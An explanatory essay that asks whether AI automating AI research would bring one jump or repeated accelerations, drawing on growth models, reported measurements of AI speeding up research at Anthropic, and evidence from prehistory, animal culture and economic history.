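Critics of these models mostly object that research needs inputs other than labour, such as the computing power AI researchers use to test their ideas. A simple way to include computing power is to set research effort equal to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 41%.

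This change can reverse the forecast. If better software multiplies the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments, λ counts for only half as much, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last. But better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Algorithmic improvements have done this for both experiments and training runs, and Forethought's 2025 paper argues that they could continue to do so. If the computing power needed per experiment is inversely proportional to A, r goes back up to 1.2. The effect of limited computing power therefore depends largely on whether a company can learn what it needs from small experiments. It probably can for many improvements, but some ideas work only in large models, and saving labour won't make those quick to test.

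Work that AI cannot yet do creates a similar limit. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 28% of its former time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic encountered this limit when its model Claude began to produce more code than people could comfortably review. AI can also take over the slow part, so the limit lasts only while people can't or won't hand over some necessary step.

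In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, which have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a better model. It is weaker for AI companies, whose staff are unusually willing to reorganise around AI and can use a new model before anyone else. A takeoff in AI research could therefore happen well before it has much effect on the rest of the economy.

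They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. This challenges the research equation more directly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the related point that much recent progress has relied on training in which a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. In that case A, as a measure of efficiency, could keep rising without AI getting better at deciding which research is worth doing.

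### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The research equation treats growth as continuous, as if every tiny gain in AI software immediately helped to produce the next. In reality, a company has to finish an improvement and put it into use before the improved system can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models these rounds explicitly. (It uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

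If research proceeds in separate rounds, A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, which requires the generation time, or length of a round, to fall towards zero. If no round can be shorter than a month, a company completes at most 120 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however quickly the gains increase.

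The paper gives an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speeds double in two years, and that AIs running on those computers do all the work of producing the next doubling. Since the AIs now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

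The generation time also has to fall fast enough, however quickly the gains per round grow. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, they shrink towards zero, but a million of them take about 14 years and the total has no upper limit. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all of them together take two years. The paper proves that growth becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the total time of the rounds is finite and their total improvement is unlimited. Even a process that adds just one unit per round meets both conditions if its rounds shorten fast enough.

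Generation times seem very unlikely to fall to zero. The paper estimates generation times of decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method, months for a better way to carry out a model's main training, and seconds for changes to the software tools around a model. But those tools are only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and an AI that kept rewriting its own tools would probably soon run out of useful changes.

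Consider again the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and let the first doubling take a year. After 20 doublings, which take about 11 years, each doubling takes three months. Under the equation, the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, take less than four more years in total. If a round can't take less than three months, and each still doubles A, only about 15 doublings fit in that time. Even with this minimum generation time, A still grows by a further factor of more than 30,000.

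Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, if each round takes the same time but brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². It grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, with the number of digits roughly doubling each time. Weitzman's recombination would produce this kind of growth if people could test every pair of ideas in each round and a fixed share of the pairs worked. Increasing returns normally produce such growth when rounds have a fixed length, but in the continuous equation it is possible only under very special conditions.

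The paper also considers it quite plausible that each round improves A by a fixed percentage. In that case, A grows exponentially at a human pace while people do the research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until A approaches some limit and levels off. The acceleration is then a one-time, though possibly enormous, gain from replacing human speed with machine speed.

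A forecaster can't distinguish these paths from a few years of data. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never make it infinite. An estimate of r above 1 is also limited evidence, because r could change later. The paper suggests that regulators require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than r and a better guide to how fast progress could be. It also warns that growth could be dangerous without having an unusual shape, since AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade's progress in a year.

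### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic began to publish figures on Claude's role in its research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time.

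These percentages are shares of the work, so they don't directly measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. To make research ten times faster, AI would also have to speed up the remaining 74% by a factor of at least 7.4. The collaborative work therefore matters more for the present pace than the work Claude leads, but its percentage share doesn't show how much it speeds up research.

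For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

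There are good reasons for caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the strongest versions of the objections about computing power and organisations, at least for tasks with clear answers.

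Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress also comes from larger training runs, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that after several months the required speed-up in labour would be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

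Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to giving each researcher a team of ten. One person working ten times faster avoids the duplicated work and coordination that ten people would have, and λ measures this difference. A model that simply adds up researchers will therefore understate the value of speed.

Others have made very different guesses about how much faster labour has to become to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight, and criticises an Anthropic estimate that implies about forty. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, making labour ten times faster would speed up progress about 2.7 times on Redwood's figure but only about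 1.5 times on Anthropic's. Claims about how much AI helps individual researchers are therefore of little use for predicting takeoff until somebody settles how faster labour converts into faster progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. When they keep only the simulated futures that match this speedup, the median date for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, including one of "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The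 forecasters all now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

The surprise is good evidence that automation has moved faster than the model predicted, but it also makes the February date less trustworthy. If the model was wrong about the previous three months because it left something out, selecting the runs that happen to match those months won't correct the omission. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

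None of this yet shows whether r is above 1. While AI is taking over more of the research, that shift alone increases research effort, so progress can speed up even if ideas are getting harder to find at a faster rate than AI is adding researchers. Once AI does nearly all the work, that source of growth ends, and progress will keep accelerating only if better AI makes up for the harder problems that remain.

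## Do prehistory, other animals and experiments show one jump or many?

Figures from AI companies cover only a few years, but the record of stone tools covers more than three million. If our ancestors gained the ability to accumulate knowledge in one step, archaeologists should find a very long stagnation, one acceleration, and then growth that continues without further changes in brains or ways of passing on knowledge. If such changes brought repeated gains, archaeologists should find several accelerations, each soon after one of these changes.

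An increase in the number of inventions per thousand years doesn't show whether there was one jump or many. A society that starts with 10 kinds of tool and adds 10% every thousand years invents one new kind in the first thousand years, but ten in a thousand years once it has 100 kinds. A single threshold can explain this pattern because the percentage growth rate stays constant. Only a rise in that rate is evidence of a further acceleration.

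### The stone-tool record

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the steps needed to make them. They ranked 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. A step is a distinct technique, and Paige and Perreault's *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* lists 33 of them. Repeating a technique doesn't add steps, so a hundred blows of the same kind count once. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a hammer stone and an anvil uses two steps.

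Paige and Perreault compared these tools with a baseline of what is possible without cumulative culture. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), they drew this baseline from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
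| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The tools are significantly more complex than the baseline only in the last 600,000 years, and Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then. The longest sequences also grew faster in this period, gaining 11 steps, compared with 3 in the preceding 1.2 million years. They gained about seven times as many steps per year, and their percentage growth rate more than tripled.

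Although this pattern resembles the stagnation and single break of the threshold view, it is not enough to show a jump, because a steadily rising line also crosses a fixed baseline at some date. The better test is whether the rate changed. Paige (2022) tried to establish this in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, a doctoral dissertation that preceded the published study. For the number of steps, accumulation most probably sped up between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago (a 90% interval).

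That date is uncertain because archaeologists have found far fewer old sites than recent ones. Only 12 of Paige's sequences were older than 770,000 years, while 44 were younger. A rare, elaborate tool is much more likely to turn up among the 44. Paige therefore reran the analysis with only about three of the younger sequences in each run, to match the density of the older period, and allowed for errors in dating and counting. The interval widened to almost the entire 3.3 million years, although the most likely dates still fell within the last million years. On a different measure, the variety of toolmaking methods at each site, Paige couldn't rule out a constant rate throughout.

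Paige also assumed exactly one shift, as a starting point for later work, so the analysis can suggest when a single break happened but not whether there were two. In the dissertation, tools first exceeded the baseline about 1.8 million years ago, so the date of the crossing depends on how one draws the baseline and how large an excess one requires.

### Was there an earlier jump?

The main candidate for an earlier jump is the hand-axe, a large stone tool flaked on both sides. The oldest known examples are about 1.76 million years old. Before then, toolmakers of the Oldowan tradition mostly struck simple sharp flakes from a core.

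Counting steps ignores how they fit together. A toolmaker may prepare the edge of a stone so that the next blow removes a better flake. Nesting steps in this way could be harder to learn than a longer list of independent steps. In an example from Querbes and colleagues, striking an Oldowan flake involves four nested levels and striking one in the late hand-axe tradition involves six. In 2026, *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared chimpanzee tool use with both traditions. On its scale of nesting, chimpanzees scored −0.46, Oldowan toolmaking −0.04 and hand-axe making 1.19. The uncertainty ranges for chimpanzees and Oldowan toolmaking overlapped.

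By this measure, the big change came with hand-axes, not with the first stone tools. But people made hand-axes for more than a million years, and the change could have come late in that period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture there, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It draws on experiments with people today rather than on step counts. These suggest that the late tools are difficult or impossible to master alone or just by watching, especially those that involve fixing a stone to a handle with adhesive.

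It is also unclear whether the earliest toolmakers needed to copy each other's methods. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) examines the argument that toolmaking was so dangerous, slow and wasteful of stone that learners must have copied experts, and finds it weak for Oldowan and early hand-axe makers. However, in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. The knowledge may have survived because each generation copied it well, or because anyone who needed a sharp edge could rediscover it. Either way, it improved little for more than a million years, as the threshold view predicts.

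Stone tools are also only part of what people made. In the Scientific American article *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, Alex Mesoudi, whose models of learning costs appeared earlier, says that ropes, nets or wooden structures could have become cumulative before stone tools did and left no trace. This is a serious problem for dating a threshold, but a smaller one for judging whether growth later sped up.

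### Did brains change first?

The dates of the tool changes fit Gingerich's dates for brain growth fairly well. Hand-axes appeared during the first period of growth, the number of steps in toolmaking changed little during the 800,000-year pause, and brains began to grow again roughly 100,000 years before Paige and Perreault's break. The repeated-gains view predicts this pattern of two accelerations, each accompanying a change in minds.

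The match is only suggestive. It consists of two coincidences in one lineage, and the uncertainty in the tool dates is much larger than the 100,000 years that supposedly separate cause from effect. Better tools could also have come first. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes a loop in which tools give access to richer food, the food supplies the energy for a larger brain, and the larger brain makes more complex foraging possible.

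Key accepts that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, but points out that this implies complex language began later than anatomy suggests. Changes in the frontal lobe, which includes an area important for speech, began after 1.7 million years ago. Perhaps those changes had little to do with language, or perhaps brains that could support language existed for a million years before it made much difference to tools. The second possibility would fit the threshold view, since a population just below an accumulation threshold gains very little from abilities that later become decisive.

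The break came before *Homo sapiens*, which appeared only about 300,000 years ago, so it cannot be what distinguishes our species. Neanderthals' ancestors had separated from ours by then, yet the two species' tools took a similar number of steps to make. In Paige's sample, Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps (median 10.5), and those made by *Homo sapiens* before 12,000 years ago took 7 to 15 (median 10). With only 6 Neanderthal toolmaking sequences and 11 of ours, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the simplest reading is that the common ancestor of both species could already accumulate knowledge.

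If so, anyone who proposes a single threshold must explain a long delay. Six hundred thousand years is about 24,000 generations. A knowledge stock that grew by only 0.1% in each generation would have become about 26 billion times as large. The longest toolmaking sequences grew from 7 steps to 18, an average of 0.004% a generation. Steps are not the same as knowledge, but no plausible conversion between them accounts for so large a difference. Growth after the break must have been extraordinarily slow or repeatedly interrupted, and something must have sped it up later. Larger populations or better language could have done so, but these are further gains, and a defender of the threshold could then claim only that crossing it made them possible.

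### Evidence from more than stone

Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, looked for such later gains in a list of 103 innovations, which includes burials, glue, fishing traps, beads, medicines and painting as well as stone tools. They dated each innovation to when archaeologists begin to find it regularly, ignoring isolated earlier examples. If we assume that people never lost an innovation, we can calculate from these dates how fast the list grew.

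| Date | Innovations so far | Growth per 100,000 years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 11 | – |
| 600,000 years ago | 18 | 4% |
| 100,000 years ago | 51 | 23% |
| End of the list | 103 | about 100% |

The percentage growth rate rose about sixfold after 600,000 years ago and then more than fourfold after 100,000 years ago. The second rise is harder to reconcile with a single jump than anything in the stone-tool counts, because brains were already close to their modern size by then.

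The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the list reflects what archaeologists choose to name separately. Eight of the innovations from the last 50,000 years are kinds of art, and painting in one colour and painting in several count as two of them. *Complexity and technological evolution*, a 2017 critique of the belief that technology always gets more complex, adds that a growing number of contributions to a field does not show that the contributions became more complex.

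Older materials have also had longer to decay. Colagè and d'Errico scored each innovation for how well it survives and how easily archaeologists can recognise it, and found no significant relationship between the scores and the innovations' ages. That makes it less likely that decay produced the whole pattern, but the test can include only innovations that archaeologists have found evidence of. They also cite research on present-day African foragers, who may leave little lasting evidence of their symbolic life, so a lack of beads is weak evidence that people lacked the abilities needed to make them.

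Colagè and d'Errico were mainly interested in how people taught each innovation. For each one, they and outside specialists judged the simplest kind of teaching that would have been enough. From about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, the main method was demonstration in which the expert deliberately slowed or exaggerated the actions. By about 300,000 years ago, explanation alongside the action had become the most important method. After about 75,000 years ago, learners mostly had to master separate skills that they could combine in different ways, as someone might learn to make glue and to shape a point before learning to assemble a spear.

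The teaching methods changed gradually, though they changed faster around 300,000 to 200,000 and 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico take this as evidence against a single biological change that created the modern mind. It is evidence against a sudden change, but we can't conclude from it that better teaching caused the accelerations, because they inferred the teaching methods from the innovations themselves. A complicated object would receive a high score for teaching even if people had taught that way long before anyone invented the object.

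A third possibility is that the percentage growth rate rose continuously, without any new change in minds or teaching, because each innovation made others easier to find, as in Weitzman's model of recombination. Because the dates are so rough, a smooth acceleration would look nearly the same as two or three overlapping jumps. The evidence is good enough to reject one jump followed by steady percentage growth, but not to determine how many jumps there were.

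### Can other animals cross the threshold?

If the threshold is the ability to copy what no individual could invent alone, other animals may already have crossed it. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether they have.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold open a drawer and put the ball inside. None did this in three months. The experimenters then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

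In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a box that a bee could open only by moving one part out of the way and then pushing another. Only the second step earned a reward. Untrained bees failed to open the box even after up to 24 days. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step as well, but about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

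These results are evidence against the idea that only humans can copy in this way, and since bees can do it with such small brains, it can't require much cognitive capability. They count less strongly against the threshold itself, because humans supplied the invention in both experiments. The animals showed that they could retain a skill (*f* in the minimal model), but not that they could improve it and pass on the improvement, which requires *a*. A few weeks or months is also a short time in which to conclude that no animal would ever find the solution.

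Animals sometimes improve on what they inherit. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, describes bighorn sheep that conservationists moved to places where hunting had wiped out earlier herds. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further each spring and became better at reaching fresh grass as it appeared higher up the mountains. The review calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals tentative. It also mentions that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years. The skill has not become much more complex in that time.

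The sheep also have a limit, because once they reach the best grass at the best time there is nothing left to improve. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that this kind of limit separates animal culture from ours. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence offspring, such as chemical marks on genes, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex. The remaining difference, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, is that animal cultures affect a few important activities, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures keep extending to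 new ones.

Morgan and Feldman keep the accumulation threshold but define it by the range of things a culture can be about. Crossing it also resembles a one-time gain, since a culture that can already extend to anything can't become more open-ended. But two open-ended cultures could differ a thousandfold in how fast they add knowledge, so later advances in minds or transmission could still bring large gains. The proposal is hard to test because a culture with a very high ceiling looks open-ended until it reaches that ceiling.

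### Children and apes

Comparisons of young children with apes have seemed to show that the human advantage lies in social learning. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. According to The Conversation, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who led the team, concluded that humans are not "generally smarter".

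Equal scores at age two show that a social advantage appears early, but they don't show that adults and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical objects, because a two-year-old is nowhere near the human limit. The testers were also human, and other primatologists objected that this made the social tasks easier for children than for apes. The case for crediting human success to passed-on knowledge would be very strong if general ability had made no difference, but Cantlon's review, which found people ahead on nearly all simple tasks, suggests that it did. The comparison between children and chimpanzees fits a threshold in social learning and repeated gains equally well, because it tests the species at one moment and can't show how many steps separated them.

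### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Population size offers a more direct test, since it can change while brains stay the same. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but archaeologists have found no evidence of either from the last 3,000 years or so. Joseph Henrich argues that this happened because the isolated population was too small to keep replacing the skills it lost.

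Critics explain the missing tools differently. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment and way of life, in which case the Tasmanians may have had little use for the missing ones. Mainlanders may also have invented some of these tools after the sea rose, so Tasmanians never had them. And Tasmanians kept using bone tools for thousands of years after the separation, which suggests that the skills eroded very slowly or that something else caused the loss. If Henrich is right, the case shows that people with fully modern brains can fall back below the threshold for their most difficult skills. But Tasmania is a single case with several plausible causes, so it is weak evidence on its own.

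In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies by counting the kinds of tool each used to gather food from the sea. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between these extremes, each doubling of population goes with about 24% more kinds of tool. Contact with other islands also seems to matter, though less consistently. Tonga had frequent contact and 55 kinds of tool, while the more isolated Manus, with a population only a quarter smaller, had 28. However, the Trobriand Islands had only 19 despite frequent contact.

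Ten societies are a small sample, and larger islands may differ in ways other than population. Still, toolkits grow with population without an obvious break, neither collapsing on small islands nor becoming unlimited on large ones. This looks more like a ceiling that rises with population, as in Mesoudi's version of Henrich's equation, than a single critical population size. If so, every large increase in connected population would bring another gain. Michael Kremer's comparison of isolated regions applies the same idea to whole continents.

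In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They noted that models produce the effect only under conditions they consider implausible, such as learners reliably finding the most skilled person to copy. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of running out of food predicts a group's tools, but the group's size doesn't. Henrich and others replied that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, not how many belong to one named group. This is a fair point about mainland hunter-gatherers, who trade and marry across group boundaries, and it may explain why the effect is easier to see on islands. But using that number also makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can count the people who shared ideas 50,000 years ago.

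### Laboratory groups

Experimenters can vary group size directly. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of this knowledge, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both designs. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers. Learners who could see the work of five people from the previous round got steadily better at an image-editing task over ten rounds, while learners with one teacher did not improve. In a second task, which began with experts trained in tying knots, skill declined faster with one teacher per learner than with five.

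Nicolas Fay and colleagues obtained the opposite result in 2019, in an experiment in which 543 people made paper planes. Each person could learn from the planes of one, two or four people in the previous round. Those with more people to learn from had better planes available to copy, but flight distances improved over the rounds only when each person had just one. Even then, they improved no more than when people practised alone. In 2016, Derex and Boyd found that groups of six did better when they were partly rather than fully connected, because the subgroups pursued different solutions before combining them.

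These experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Making a net or a knot requires a correct procedure that novices can easily get wrong, so extra teachers can supply steps that one of them leaves out. Anyone can make a paper plane that flies a little, and improve it alone by trying again. The experiments can't locate a threshold in real societies, because the largest group had 16 members and each session was short. They do support the mechanism by which population size could produce repeated gains, but only for skills that are hard to learn.

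Fay's team also suggested that extra models may not have helped because people could not hold several different planes in working memory, and so failed to pick out and copy the best one. This explanation rests on an exploratory analysis. If it is right, a learner with a better memory would gain more from a larger population, and an estimate of what population adds for human learners would be too low for more capable learners.

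## Does economic history show one jump or many?

Human brains changed little over the period that economic history covers, so they can't explain most of what happened in it. World output took about 1,000 years to double after AD 1, and has since doubled in as little as 15. The acceleration must have come mainly from larger numbers of people, better institutions and tools, or better ways of passing on knowledge. Christiano lists the successive doublings in the essay *Hyperbolic growth*:

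| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The percentage growth rate has clearly risen over time. This doesn't show that people kept finding better ways to pass on knowledge, because growth could also speed up in a population that crossed a single threshold long ago and then just got larger.

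### More people, more discoveries

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, showed how this could happen. In his model, output depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land stays fixed:

Y = A × p^α

Because α is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the food. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births equal deaths. Better technology therefore raises population rather than income per person. If land accounts for a third of output, so that α is two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement supports 33% more people.

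Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. A plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers copy it than if ten do. If g is the average person's research productivity, technology grows at the rate g × p. Combining this with the Malthusian assumption gives

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers, so population would become infinite by a fixed date. In 1960, three engineers extrapolated a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

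The model produces endless acceleration without any improvement in brains or in the transmission of knowledge. Cognitive capability enters only through g. If people became twice as inventive, growth would double at every population size, just as it would with twice as many people. But g is constant in the model, so a good fit to history doesn't test whether smarter people are interchangeable with more people.

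Kremer tested the prediction that larger populations grow faster, using estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as his model implies. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. If technology had improved at a rate unrelated to population, larger populations would not have grown faster.

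The pattern ended in the late twentieth century, when population kept rising but its growth rate fell from a peak of about 2% a year. To explain this, Kremer adds the assumption that people have fewer children once they become rich enough. If ideas get harder to find, so that each discovery adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the model still predicts that the population growth rate rises with population, though less than proportionally.

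### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer's other test compares places instead of dates. When the ice melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several populations that had similar technology and presumably similar brains. If larger populations discover more, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when European ships reconnected them. Kremer gives these estimates for about 1500:

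| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had the simplest toolkit of the inhabited regions. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

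Population may not be the cause of this ranking. A large landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same order even if people learned nothing from each other. The model also predicts population densities less well than it predicts the ranking. When Kremer chose g to match the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate.

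The comparison works only for regions without contact. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than the far more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because Belgians can use technology invented elsewhere and have the education and institutions to do so. The relevant population is everyone whose discoveries reach a place. Henrich made the same argument when he defended his theory against studies of hunter-gatherer groups.

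### Hanson's growth modes

A series of separate jumps can produce much the same curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the economy as a succession of "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. If a large bank account earns 1% and a small one earns 10%, their total at first grows at little more than 1%, but its growth speeds up as the small account overtakes the large one, although neither interest rate has changed.

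| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

These figures come from Hanson's preferred version, which lets modes compete with or help each other. In it, farming largely replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, so the change was sharp. The change from farming to industry was gradual because the two helped each other. A simpler version adds up four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, but the 58-year mode has no obvious historical meaning.

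Hanson checked both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900, which is a better test than fitting a curve to the whole record. The simpler version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold growth.

The preferred version also seems to overestimate growth this century. At the changeover in 2020, when the old and new modes contribute equally, its figures imply growth of about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every twelve or thirteen years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

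Each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next speedup is as large, the economy will double about every two weeks. Another version of Hanson's paper gives the doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that within a century or so, a transition lasting less than five years will leave the economy doubling at least monthly. He notes that his model can be tested on prehistory, since it implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago instead of a sudden revolution in behaviour 50,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico's list of innovations roughly fits that prediction. But the estimate of the next mode's speed depends on two past transitions, or three if one counts the change from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

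### Roodman's statistical model

Kremer's regression treats random shocks as if they did not feed into later growth. In reality, a plague that kills a third of the population also delays the discoveries those people and their descendants would have made. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, allows for this with a model in which chance acts at every moment. Its core is

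growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

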